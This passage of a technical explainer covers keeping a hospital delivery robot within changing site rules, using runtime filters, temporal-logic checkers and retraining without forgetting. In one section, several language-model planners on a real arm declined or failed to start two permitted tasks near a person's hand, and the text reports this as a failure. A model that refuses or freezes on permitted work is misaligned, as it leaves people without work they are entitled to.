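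Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. It measures whether a planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Parada gives no scores. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, calls the benchmark necessary but insufficient because it does not address what a particular robot may do at a particular site. A more immediate obstacle for the hospital is that Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids using the model for safety-critical work and lists healthcare as its first example.

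### Judging and acting

A good score on questions shows that a model can recognise a violation when someone presents the scene and asks about it. At the Ward 4 doors, the model has to notice the lamp without being asked, at every planner call during a delivery. A fixed question also cannot capture changing risks. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, notes that a single action can immediately change the risks around a robot.

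Repetition alone makes the task harder. Suppose the robot waits at the doors for a minute and its planner runs every five seconds, which makes 12 judgements. If each is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong "go" is

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11.4%

The real figure could be much lower, because a model that looks at the same scene 12 times will tend to give the same answer each time. But a 99% score on single questions doesn't mean that the robot stays out on 99% of its visits.

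Tests in which the models control something are more informative. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six recent models control of a robot and four unsafe instructions. Four of the models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object, but refusing in most trials is a low bar for such an instruction.

Zhu and colleagues ran a larger test, with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real arm. In one, the robot had to move a cup to a coaster with a laptop in the way. In another, a cat jumped into the laundry basket just as the robot was about to put a dumbbell there. They tested each model first with no written policy, then with the 13 rules plus three automatic checks, or gates, which used the same rules and could block a task or an action. A run counted as harmful if the robot caused damage or probably would have without intervention.

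| Model | Simulation, no policy | Simulation, policy and gates | Real arm, no policy | Real arm, policy and gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
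| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

Every model did less harm with the policy and the gates. The researchers always added both together, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from the policy text alone. Their logs provide partial evidence for tasks that were harmful from the start, such as putting a phone in water. In simulation with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the first gate stopped about half of these tasks and the planner refused the rest.

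Gemini 4 Argon was the safest model in simulation without any rules, but it gained the least from having them and ended up behind both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. A generally careful model is not necessarily good at following the rules it is given, and a hospital with a new site rule needs a model that will follow it. Part of the harm from GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 came from unstable movements, such as hitting the table, which no wording of the rules could have prevented.

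The zero harm rates on the real arm are weaker evidence than they look, because each model attempted each task only once. A robot that does harm in 20% of runs would still complete 13 runs without harm about one time in eighteen.

Tests on the real arm also showed over-application that hadn't appeared in simulation. In two of the tasks, a person's hand was in the scene from the start. The robot had to move a cleaver around the hand in one and put a small knife down close to it in the other. In similar simulated scenes, the two GPT models rarely declined. On the real arm, the GPT models, Claude and Gemini completed neither task safely, with or without the policy. They often didn't start, although they succeeded at all 11 other tasks with the policy and gates. A delivery robot that worked well in a simulated ward could likewise freeze in a real one full of patients and visitors.

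### Old episodes and new rules

Some robots keep records of earlier jobs and add the most relevant ones to the planner's prompt. Suppose the robot has to take linen to Ward 4 while the light is on. Typical retrieval software turns the new task into a list of numbers, q, does the same for each stored episode, e, and picks the episodes with the highest similarity:

sim(q, e) = (q · e) / (‖q‖ ‖e‖)

This formula does not include the rules in force. The closest match may well be last month's linen delivery, which went straight down the Ward 4 corridor and was labelled "success". The prompt would then contain both a rule against that route and a worked example of taking it.

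The idea that the example could override the rule is inferred from how retrieval works, not measured. Zhu and colleagues included memory tasks, but these test whether a robot remembers a limit that someone stated earlier. Excluding GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7, they saw only two failures. In one, Claude Opus 5.5 put a pear on the plate of a user who had mentioned a pear allergy in the previous round. Better recall would prevent that kind of mistake but could make the Ward 4 problem worse. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues found that extra history barely changed a planner's performance, which is mildly reassuring, but they measured success at tasks rather than obedience to a new rule.

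Deleting every old Ward 4 episode would be wasteful. Most of those deliveries probably took place with the light off and are still good examples, and they may hold useful details about the lift or the nurses' station. Unfortunately, the records may not show whether the light was on, since it didn't matter then. The hospital could label each episode with the version of the rules in force at the time. Its software could then leave out older episodes that cross the corridor, or add a warning that they predate the isolation rule. (Stored training recordings raise a similar problem when the developer retrains the policy.)

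Saved skills are harder to deal with. A skill called "deliver to Ward 4" may contain the entire route, while the planner is given only its name. Zhu and colleagues' gates have a related limitation. They check a long skill before it starts, but while it runs they check only gripper openings and pouring. Engineers would have to open each saved skill that enters the corridor and add a stop at the doors.

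To test whether old episodes are a problem, the engineers could run the planner on the same scenes with its memory on and then off, and count how often it plans to enter while the light is on. They should also include scenes with the light off, and repeat the test after a few months. By then the memory will have filled with episodes of the robot waiting outside Ward 4, which could make the planner more likely to wait when the way is clear.

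## Enforcing the rule with a filter outside the learned policy

A rule in the prompt works only if the planner follows it. A runtime filter checks each movement after the policy proposes it, so it can enforce a rule that is new to both the planner and the policy. Installing the filter doesn't change the weights, and switching it off restores the hospital robot's previous behavior.

The update therefore leaves the robot's stored skills intact, but the robot may not be able to use them. If a filter pushes the delivery robot half a metre sideways at a door, the policy has to continue from a position that may not appear in any of its training recordings. The filter may also block the only movement the policy ever outputs, leaving the robot stuck until somebody fetches it.

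### The barrier condition

Many movement filters use a control barrier function. An engineer writes a function h(x) of the robot's state x (its position, speed and so on) that is zero or more in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. For a minimum distance of 0.5 metres from people, h is the distance minus 0.5. At every moment, the filter then requires

dh/dt ≥ −a·h

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and a is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Far from a person, h is large and may shrink quickly. Near the limit it may shrink only slowly, and at the limit it may not shrink at all.

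If a = 1 per second and a robot is 1.2 metres from a person who is standing still, then h = 0.7 and the robot may approach at up to 0.7 m/s. If it always approaches as fast as the condition allows, h falls as 0.7e^(−t). The robot is 26 centimetres from the limit after one second and 3.5 centimetres from it after three, and it never crosses the limit. The person's speed also counts, so if the person is walking towards the robot at 1 m/s when they are 1.2 metres apart, the robot has to retreat at 0.3 m/s or more.

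Out of all the actions that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the policy wanted:

u* = argmin ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −a·h

At 1.2 metres, the filter leaves a request for 0.5 m/s unchanged and reduces a request for 0.9 m/s to 0.7 m/s. *VLSA* (2025) describes AEGIS, a filter of this kind that works on the output of a VLA without retraining the model. AEGIS represents the robot's hand and the relevant obstacles as ellipsoids and calculates h from their geometry.

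### Changing the limit on a running robot

If the hospital raises the minimum distance to 1.0 metre, the engineer changes one number. For the robot at 1.2 metres, h drops from 0.7 to 0.2, and the permitted approach speed drops from 0.7 to 0.2 m/s. If the robot was moving at full speed with a tray of cups, it has to brake hard the moment the update arrives.

A robot standing 0.8 metres from a patient complied with the old limit, but h is now −0.2 and the condition reads dh/dt ≥ 0.2, so the robot must back away at 0.2 m/s or more. This is reasonable in an empty corridor, but on a ward there may be a nurse or a drip stand behind the robot, and the formula does not account for them. The engineers could add a second condition for obstacles behind the robot, but then there may be no movement that satisfies both.

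An update therefore needs a transition procedure as well as a new limit. The simplest procedure is to load the new limit only when a robot is docked or already satisfies it. VDA 5050 makes this fairly easy for zones, since robots start using a new zone set only after a separate command.

The engineers could also raise the limit gradually. If the minimum distance grows from 0.5 to 1.0 metre over ten seconds, it grows at 0.05 m/s, so the robot's speed away from the person must be at least 0.05 − h. The robot at 0.8 metres can stay where it is for five seconds. It then backs away at no more than 0.05 m/s, a quarter of the speed that the sudden change required, and reaches 1.0 metre as the increase ends. It never breaks the limit in force at the time. The drawback is that robots can stay closer than 1.0 metre to people for a few seconds longer. That is fine for a rule about comfort, but after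 an injury the hospital would probably prefer to stop every robot and have staff move them clear.

Skipping the transition can also invalidate a safety proof. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) prove by induction that their filter keeps the robot safe, showing that if the robot is safe now, it will be safe at the next step. The proof only holds if the robot starts in a safe state. If an update redefines "safe" in the middle of a delivery, the robot may already be in a state that the new definition counts as unsafe.

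### What a blocked policy does next

The same researchers measured how filters affect learned skills. They used diffusion policies, which gradually turn random noise into short sequences of actions. A simulated robot arm had to complete three tabletop tasks while a ball moved about on the table. Without safety interventions, the policy succeeded in 70% of runs. Adding a barrier-function filter, with the policy's weights unchanged, reduced this to 4%, with 11% success on the easiest task and none on the other two.

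They repeated the comparison on a real arm, which sorted red blocks into a box while a person took green ones from the same table. The barrier filter kept pushing the arm away from the person's hand and into positions that the demonstrations didn't cover, and the arm often failed to recover. The filtered policy completed 43% of runs, compared with 77% for the unfiltered policy, which broke the safety rule in every run.

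Römer and colleagues' own filter completed 80%, with no violations. It first turns the policy's next few movements into a smooth path. It then repeatedly calculates everywhere the arm and the person could reach before the arm can stop. If those regions overlap unsafely, the arm brakes without leaving the path. Once the person has moved away, the policy continues from a position it would have passed through anyway. The researchers also left speed out of the policy's inputs so that slowing down alone would not create an unfamiliar situation.

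Braking along the path works very well around people, because they move out of the way. But if the corridor is closed, a robot that can only brake would stop at the Ward 4 doors and wait for as long as the light was on. The researchers leave fixed obstacles to future work.

Barrier filters can get stuck at fixed obstacles too. The policy commands a forward movement, the filter cancels it, and the same thing happens at the next step. Park, Hong and colleagues (2026) try to steer the robot around the obstacle in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their software checks whether the policy's next few movements run into an obstacle. If they do, it compares routes to the left and right and adds a pull towards the better one, still subject to the barrier condition. The route's last waypoint leads back to the policy's original path.

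The gain was small. On simulated tasks with obstacles, the robot completed 49.69% of runs without a collision, up from 47.19% with AEGIS. The published percentages fit a total of 320 runs, which would make the difference eight runs. Results improved by almost 14 percentage points on one group of tasks and got worse by about 6 on another.

More worryingly, the robot still hit something in about a third of runs with either filter, even though the barrier condition was supposed to be absolute. The condition covers only the shapes in the formula, so an ellipsoid around the hand presumably does not protect the elbow.

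Some filters prevent accidents by stopping the robot from doing its task. In an example from *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a filter stopped a robot from spilling a bag's contents but also from lifting the bag. Qin and colleagues' filter had the same problem, with zero task success. At Ward 4, the filter should notify the planner when it blocks the route through the doors, so the planner can look for another corridor or call a nurse. If the filter still intervenes on most trips, the engineers could use constrained reinforcement learning, which rewards success while limiting violations.

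### Finding the states where it is already too late

The protection a barrier function gives depends on the engineer's choice of h. "Distance minus 0.5" ignores the robot's stopping distance. A loaded robot that travels at 1 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s² needs half a metre to stop. If it is 0.4 metres short of the Ward 4 line at that speed, it hasn't broken the rule yet, but it can't stop before crossing the line.

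Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method for calculating all such states. It starts from the failure set, the states that break the rule, which an engineer describes with a function g(s) that is zero or less inside the set. It then works out a value V(s), the smallest g that the robot would meet from state s onwards if it did its best to stay safe. In a version that moves in discrete steps,

V(s) = min{ g(s), max V(next state) }

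where the maximum is over all the actions available to the robot. The computer sets V equal to g at first and repeats the calculation until the values settle. The states where V ends up at zero or less form the backward reachable tube, from which the robot may be unable to avoid the failure set whatever it does. The fuller version also includes a disturbance, such as wheel slip, that always pushes in the worst direction. Outside the tube, the filter leaves the robot's normal controller in charge. At the edge it takes over and applies the safest action available.

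The classical method takes much more computing time with each added state variable. With 100 steps each for two position coordinates and the heading, the computer must calculate a million values. Adding speed raises that to 100 million, and a robot arm has far more than four variables. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) note in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* that the method assumes few state variables, known dynamics and a failure set specified by hand.

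### Spoken rules that redraw the safe set

Santos and colleagues' caution-tape robot uses this method with three state variables. Its image-recognition model draws boxes around whatever matches the instructions given so far. A depth camera measures the distance to each point, so the software can project the boxes onto the floor and add them to the failure set. The software ignores points beyond a certain distance, because a box around the tape also contains some background, which would otherwise count as forbidden floor.

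The safe set then has to change while the robot is driving. Calculating V from scratch would take too long, so the software starts from the old values, which researchers call warm starting. A new patch of forbidden floor mostly affects the states near it, so most of the old values are still right.

The researchers gave a simulated robot its instruction 6, 9 or 12 seconds into the run to test how late a rule could arrive. At 9 seconds the filtered robot still kept clear, but the unfiltered one could not turn in time. At 12 seconds the instruction came too late for both. During the 3-second recalculation, a robot moving at the simulation's top speed of 1 m/s would cover 3 metres. If a nurse said "stay out" when the robot was two metres from the Ward 4 doors, it could be inside before the new safe set was ready. The robot could avoid this by stopping until the calculation finishes.

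The real robot took 26.2 seconds to go around the tape, while a version that drove through the taped area took 17.6. The filter was in control for 29% of the real robot's trip and 62% of the trip in the simulated hallway. Santos and colleagues report whether the robot obeyed in each test but give no rate over many runs, so the tests show that the method can work but not how often.

The update rule adds new forbidden areas to the failure set but never removes them, which matters for the isolation light. The robot would keep avoiding a taped area after a cleaner had removed the tape. A hospital would need a way to cancel a constraint and a rule about who may do so.

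In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) extended the idea to more kinds of rule. A language model (GPT-4o) turns each instruction into a short form with fields for the type of rule, the object, the distance to keep and the maximum speeds. In 60 attempts on 12 instructions, it filled in the form correctly 52 times and asked for clarification the other 8 times, which is much better than filling it in wrongly. The camera software then traces each object's outline instead of drawing a box around it. With rules about no-go areas, the robot obeyed in every run but ran out of time in 5% because it had marked too large an area. With Santos and colleagues' way of marking areas, those figures were 70% and 45%.

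These are the simulation results for the other kinds of rule, with five runs per instruction:

| Kind of rule | Runs | Obeyed the rule | Obeyed and reached the goal | Timed out, area too large | Timed out, filter kept overriding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not pass beneath something | 25 | 100% | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| Keep a distance | 10 | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Slow down near something | 30 | 93% | 90% | 3% | 0% |
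| Two rules together | 15 | 93% | 73% | 13% | 7% |
| Vague caution, such as "be extra careful near stairs" | 10 | 100% | 60% | 20% | 20% |

The last column counts runs in which a free route existed but the filter still kept the robot from its goal. Vague rules were the most likely to stop the robot permanently, which is another reason to write "stay 1 metre from the stairs" if that is what the hospital means.

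This filter gives up the proof of safety to gain flexibility. It tries random sequences of movements over a short period ahead and picks the safest it finds, rather than calculating the whole safe set. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this gives no formal guarantee that one safe state will lead to another. They argue that a slow robot can nearly always brake in time, which seems fair for a delivery robot in a quiet corridor. Their simulation also assumed perfect knowledge of the robot's position, noise-free sensors and stationary surroundings.

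Rules about spilling or knocking things over are harder, because no simple distance describes them. Engineers can train a neural network to estimate V directly from camera images, but they usually have to train a new filter for each new rule. *AnySafe* (2025) removes that need by letting the user supply a picture of the situation to avoid. Tabbara and colleagues trained a single filter that takes the rule as text, such as "avoid the milk box".

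The filter helped, but far too little to rely on. In a pick-and-place task, it reduced the share of runs in which the robot hit a forbidden object from 76% to 46%, but also reduced task success from 100% to 40%. In a test with one forbidden object and one harmless object, collisions with the forbidden one rose from 26% to 52% when the objects were new to the filter. The researchers used the simulator to label violations during the filter's training because the vision-language models they tried were too unreliable. The best, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4% of violations, and two of the eleven detected none.

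### Checking a planner's steps

Distances and speeds cannot express a rule about order, such as "disinfect the wheels before leaving Ward 4". For these, researchers use temporal logic, a formal language for what must always hold, what must eventually happen and what must not happen until something else has. The core of the isolation rule could be

G (enter_ward4 → (light_off ∨ nurse_called))

which reads "always, if the robot enters Ward 4, then the light is off or a nurse has called". This basic form of temporal logic has no clock. To make a nurse's call lapse after two minutes, the engineers need either a timed version of the logic or a separate timer that switches nurse_called back to false.

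*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early checker of this kind for language-model planners. A language model translates an English rule into a formula, and a human expert checks the formula, which is easier than writing one. Software then converts it into an automaton, a chart of the situations the robot can be in and the moves the rule still allows from each. The checker follows each step the planner proposes on this chart and rejects any step that breaks the rule or makes it impossible to satisfy later. For example, the rule "Close the fridge if you have opened it" allows the robot to open the fridge, but not to finish the job with the door open.

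A rejected step goes back to the planner with an explanation. Without one, the planner would probably propose much the same step again. The researchers tested the system with GPT-4 on 20 simulated household tasks, each with five rules, and report that it kept strictly to the rules. This result is unsurprising because the checker received the location of every object, and whether the fridge was open, directly from the simulator.

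Later systems also handle steps that this one assumed were already done. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) presents RoboGuard, which starts from broad rules such as "do not harm humans". A language model without access to the user's messages combines these rules with the robot's current map of its surroundings to write the formulas. This saves the expert's time and protects the rules from a malicious user, but makes the formulas less reliable. RoboGuard did worse than a plain language-model judge in the 70-case comparison.

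Checking just before each action seems to matter most for rules about timing. *SafeMind* (2025) found these rules the hardest for language-model planners, partly because the models miscounted steps and their plans were too coarse to specify exact moments. With a monitor that checked every constraint immediately before execution, success on the timing rules reached 84.0%, compared with 20.4% for one planner without the monitor.

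The translation step has the worst results. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) convert written laboratory rules into monitors that pass, change or block a robot's actions. They trained a language model on 812 examples expanded from 203 original rules. On rules from sources it hadn't seen in training, the condition it wrote matched the human version exactly only 23.1% of the time. An exact match is a strict test, and some of the other conditions may have worked just as well. In simulation, the rate of unsafe events was 39.5% when the untrained model did the translating and 23.8% with the full system, so better translation reduced the rate considerably, but many unsafe events remained.

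LabGuard also rejects or flags rules that it cannot turn into a monitor. This is the right design as long as somebody reads the flags. Otherwise, staff will think a rule is being enforced when it isn't.

### What the guarantees assume

A filter's formal guarantee is that the robot will not enter the failure set if it starts in a safe state, its sensors are accurate to within a stated error, the robot and the people around it move within stated limits, and the formula expresses the rule as its author intended. The proof does not establish that these conditions hold.

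Perception is the condition most likely to fail. If a camera misses the lit lamp on 2% of visits, even a perfect filter will let the robot in on those visits. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor meant to make this step measurable. Monitors normally need sensor readings as true-or-false statements. This one compares the current camera view with reference views, such as pictures of the lit lamp, and uses calibration data to set the threshold for a match. The calibrated error rate is useful, but it holds only while the ward resembles the calibration data. New lighting or a different lamp would require a new calibration, which a lamp wired to fleet control would not need.

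The model of how things move can also be wrong. A robot approaching a limit at the maximum permitted speed must brake at a²h, which is a gentle 0.7 m/s² when a = 1 and h = 0.7. If an engineer raises a to 3 to speed up deliveries, the robot is allowed to approach at 2.1 m/s and must be able to brake at 6.3 m/s², which is probably too much for a robot loaded with linen on a wet floor. Römer and colleagues' proof also assumes a maximum speed for people, so it wouldn't cover someone who stumbled towards the arm faster than that.

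Mistakes in translating a rule into a formula are the hardest to notice, because the rest of the system works as designed. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, points out that a planner given the wrong formula will follow it and pursue the wrong task. If someone wrote "and" instead of "or" in the Ward 4 formula, the robot would wait for a nurse's call even with the light off, and the log would show no violations.

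The infection-control team can't be expected to read temporal logic, but they can say what the robot should do in twenty concrete situations, such as "light on, call three minutes old, urgent medicine on board". An engineer can then run the formula on the same situations and compare the results with the team's answers.

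## Retraining the robot without losing earlier skills

If the runtime filter intervenes on most trips past a patient's bed, the engineers may retrain the policy. The robot might then carry hot drinks correctly but start missing the lift door. Several experiments from 2026 measured how much of its earlier skill a robot loses during retraining and which precautions help. The robots learned new tasks rather than new rules, so the experiments did not test whether old safety constraints survive.

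### Measuring what a robot has forgotten

Researchers usually train a policy on several tasks in turn and, after each stage, test it on every task so far. Write c(i, j) for the score on task i after training on tasks 1 to j. For K tasks, backward transfer (BWT) is

BWT = 1/(K − 1) × Σ [c(i, K) − c(i, i)], summed over i = 1 to K − 1

Here c(i, i) is the policy's score on task i just after learning it, and c(i, K) is its score on that task at the end. A negative BWT means the robot forgot something. The sum omits the last task because no training came after it.

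In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught a real robot five single-arm tasks: stacking bowls, hanging up a cup, pressing a button, folding a towel and pushing a box. The policy was pi-0.5, a VLA with about 2.7 billion weights from the company Physical Intelligence. After plain fine-tuning on each task in turn, it scored 20, 0, 20 and 32 out of 100 on the first four tasks, a mean of 18. The researchers report a BWT of −81, so its mean score on those tasks must have been 18 + 81 = 99 when it had just learned them.

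The robot gets credit for partial progress, so these scores are not success rates. Bringing the gripper within 3 cm of the bowl earns a quarter of the points for stacking. A robot that always reached the bowl and never picked it up would score 25, so a robot that scored 20 may not have stacked a single bowl.

Negative backward transfer (NBT) reverses the sign, so positive values mean forgetting. Unfortunately, researchers calculate it in different ways. Hu and colleagues, in *Simple Recipe Works*, use only the final test, which makes their NBT equal to −BWT. Liu and colleagues, in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, average over every later test. For task k they calculate

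NBT_k = 1/(K − k) × Σ [c(k, k) − c(k, j)], summed over j = k + 1 to K

and then average over the tasks. Suppose the first of ten tasks works perfectly until the last stage and then fails completely. The final-test version counts a loss of 1 for that task, and the version that averages over later tests counts only 1/9. The units differ too. Hu and colleagues give percentages and Liu and colleagues give fractions, so an NBT of 0.3 is negligible in one paper and serious in the other.

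Any average can also hide the loss of a single skill, so engineers need the score for each skill as well. If the delivery robot learned 20 skills in turn and lost only the first, using the lift, its BWT would be −100/19, or about −5.3. That would look like a mild loss, even though the robot could no longer leave the ground floor.

### Four ways to protect old skills

The usual baseline is sequential training, which means fine-tuning on each new task with no precautions against forgetting earlier ones. The best-known precaution, experience replay, requires keeping old recordings.

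Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) keeps no recordings. It makes it costly to change the weights on which the old tasks depend. At the end of a task, the software calculates the average squared gradient F for each weight, and a large F means that changing this weight would affect the task a lot. Training on the next task then minimises

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) × Σ F_d (θ_d − θ*_d)²

where θ* stands for the weights at the end of the old task, d runs over the weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This could suit a hospital that doesn't want to keep camera images of its patients. However, EWC stores two extra numbers for every weight it protects. For all of pi-0.5, at two bytes per number, that is about 11 gigabytes. Zhu and colleagues' 4,000 recordings take up 35 gigabytes, so the 100 recordings in their replay buffer should need less than one.

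With separate adapters, engineers freeze the main model and train a new LoRA correction for each task. The robot uses each adapter only for the task it was trained on. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, an adapter has about 100 million weights, compared with 7 billion in the model. Training a new adapter doesn't change the old ones, so this design prevents forgetting entirely. But the robot has to identify which task it is doing, and improving one adapter doesn't improve the others. Engineers would have to train a rule that applies to every delivery, such as the isolation rule, into every delivery adapter.

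Weight merging accepts only part of a change. The engineers fine-tune the policy as usual and then set

θ_merged = θ_old + m (θ_trained − θ_old)

with m between 0 and 1. Hu and colleagues used 0.5. This requires only a copy of the old weights, and only until the merge is finished. The drawback is that half of a weight change may not produce half of the new behaviour, or anything useful. A delivery robot could end up slowing down at the Ward 4 doors and then driving in.

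### Replay step by step

Replay has two main settings. The buffer share determines how many old recordings the engineers keep, and the replay frequency determines how often training uses them. Zhu and colleagues' procedure with their usual settings, 20% for both, is:

1. Train on the first task for 4,000 steps, with 128 examples per step.
2. Put a random 20% of that task's recordings into the buffer, which is 100 out of 500 for a single-arm task.
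3. Train on the next task. At each step, use examples from the buffer with probability 0.2 and examples of the new task otherwise.
4. Run 4,000 / (1 − 0.2) = 5,000 steps, so that the new task still gets about 4,000.
5. After task k, cut each earlier task's share to 20%/k by discarding recordings at random, and add the same share from the new task. Return to step 3.

The buffer's total size therefore stays about the same while each task's share shrinks. With 500 recordings per task, the buffer holds 100 recordings after the first task, then 50 of each task after the second, 33 after the third, 25 after the fourth and 20 after the fifth.

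With this procedure, the five single-arm tasks ended at an average of 97.2, compared with 31.4 without replay, and BWT rose from −81.0 to +1.5. For five two-armed tasks, such as folding a T-shirt, the average rose from 38.3 to 97.2 and BWT from −68.6 to +1.9.

The researchers then varied the buffer share. At 2%, BWT was still +0.25, but at 0.2% it fell to −8.95. By their formula, a 2% share leaves only two recordings per task from the fourth task onwards, and a 0.2% share leaves one.

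Replay frequency mattered more. BWT was −21.1 at a frequency of 0.05, −8.75 at 0.1, +1.50 at 0.2 and +8.68 at 0.5. However, the researchers found that replay at 0.5 made the robot worse at learning new tasks. The high BWT is consistent with this, since the earlier tasks had room to improve because the robot had learned them less well. Scores cannot exceed 100, so a gain of 8.68 means that those tasks averaged at most 91.3 when the robot had just learned them.

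Replay also beat joint training, in which the policy learns all the tasks together for the same 24,000 steps. Joint training averaged 82.6 on the single-arm tasks and 83.2 on the two-armed ones. The single-arm gap depends heavily on the button-pressing task, where joint training scored 33.3. If it had scored 100 there, it would have averaged 95.9, close to replay's 97.2. The two-armed result is more convincing because replay was ahead on all five tasks.

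A longer test of ten tasks alternated between single-arm and two-armed ones. With the usual settings, the robot lost much of its two-armed skill whenever it learned a single-arm task. Zhu and colleagues think recordings of single-arm tasks train the unused arm to do nothing. They raised the replay frequency to 0.3 and drew two-armed examples twice as often as single-arm ones, and BWT was then −2.7. They chose these settings after seeing the problem in the same sequence of tasks, so a new sequence might need different ones.

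All of these results come from a single random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as which recordings stay in the buffer. With only one or two recordings per task, a different selection could change the result considerably. Small differences, such as the one between +0.25 and +1.50, mean little, but the difference between −81 and +1.5 is so large that luck is unlikely to explain it.

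### Three studies that seem to disagree

Liu and colleagues worked in simulation with LIBERO, a benchmark of household tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove. They tested two pretrained VLAs with about 3 billion weights each, Physical Intelligence's Pi0 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5. Each model learned ten tasks in turn by copying demonstrations. The replay buffer held 1,000 single frames per task, about 15 to 20% of the data, and half of the examples in each training step were old. These are the NBT values for a set of similar tasks (LIBERO-Object) and a more varied set (LIBERO-10):

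| Model and tasks | Sequential training | EWC | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0, similar tasks | 0.696 | 0.608 | −0.007 |
| Pi0, varied tasks | 0.562 | 0.543 | −0.070 |
| GR00T, similar tasks | 0.752 | 0.766 | 0.004 |
| GR00T, varied tasks | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.082 |

Replay nearly eliminated forgetting, and EWC barely helped. The paper's title is a little misleading, since the pretrained models resisted forgetting only with replay. Pretraining made a small replay buffer more effective. With a buffer of 100 frames per task, about 2% of the data, three small policies trained from scratch had average NBTs between 0.46 and 0.52 on the three easier task sets, compared with 0.117 for Pi0 and 0.184 for GR00T.

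The abstract claims that replay sometimes achieves zero forgetting even with a small buffer, and the introduction gives 2% as the example. This is generous, since the main text puts NBT at around 0.1 to 0.2 for that buffer size, and even this range leaves out the varied tasks, where Pi0 reached 0.229 and GR00T 0.525. Of the eight combinations of model and task set, only Pi0 on the similar tasks, at 0.043 ± 0.072, was indistinguishable from zero.

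Hu and colleagues reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that sequential training works well without replay. They also worked mostly with LIBERO, using OpenVLA-OFT, a 7-billion-weight VLA, with five tasks in each sequence and three random seeds. NBT was 0.3%, 1.0% and −2.4% on three task sets. The other methods barely improved retention and often reduced learning. On the first set, for example, final success was 81.2% with sequential training, 80.2% with replay, 79.6% with separate adapters, 66.1% with EWC and 66.0% with weight merging.

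The main difference is in how the policy learned. Hu and colleagues used on-policy reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns only from its own recent attempts. Their software runs the task in groups of eight attempts, gives each attempt a reward R of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and calculates

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. This reinforces actions the policy already takes some of the time, so the policy changes gradually. Copying demonstrations is more disruptive because it raises the probability of the demonstrated action even if the policy would almost never have chosen it.

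In the ablations, the researchers removed one ingredient at a time on the first task set:

| Version | Final success | NBT | Success on tasks outside the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 81.2% | 0.3% | 57.1% |
| Demonstrations instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9% | 78.7% | 1.1% |
| All weights trained, no LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9% | 0.0% |
| Small policy (12 million weights) | 13.1% | 11.4% | 0.0% |

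The last column shows success on tasks left out of the training, which matters because no update to a working robot will include training on everything it can do. Success on these tasks rose from 51.5% to 57.1% with the full method but fell almost to zero with every other version.

The small policy's NBT was only 11.4% because it had little left to forget. Its final scores imply that it scored at most 28% on the earlier tasks even just after training on them, after starting at 66.8%. The version without LoRA also got worse at the tasks it was training on, which suggests that its training was unstable. The researchers kept the other training settings the same, but training all the weights often needs smaller steps, so a better-tuned version might have forgotten less.

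They also looked for reasons why a large model forgets less. Using the same importance values F as in EWC, they measured how far the new task's gradient g falls on weights that matter for old knowledge:

E = Σ F_d g_d² / Σ g_d²

After scaling F so that its largest value is 1, the researchers got 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one. In the large model, the new task mostly changes weights that matter little for the old knowledge. LoRA's small number of trainable weights cannot be the whole explanation, because raising the correction's rank from 32 to 512 still gave an NBT of only 0.6%. They also noticed that full training changed some layers far more than others, while LoRA spread the changes more evenly.

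Converting the results to the same units removes most of the disagreement. Here 1 stands for losing the full score, and negative numbers are improvements:

| | Liu and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Simulation | Simulation | Real arms |
| Learning | Demonstrations | The policy's own attempts | Demonstrations |
| Weights trained | Partly LoRA (Pi0), action part only (GR00T) | LoRA | All |
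| Loss without replay | 0.56 to 0.76 | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0.69 to 0.81 |
| Loss with replay | −0.07 to 0.08 | 0.00 to 0.05 | −0.02 |

Without replay, every policy trained on demonstrations forgot most of what it had learned. Hu and colleagues' own ablation, with a loss of 0.79, is consistent with this. Training fewer weights did not prevent the forgetting. Pi0 and GR00T both forgot heavily, even though Pi0 used LoRA for its language and action parts and GR00T's vision and language parts stayed frozen.

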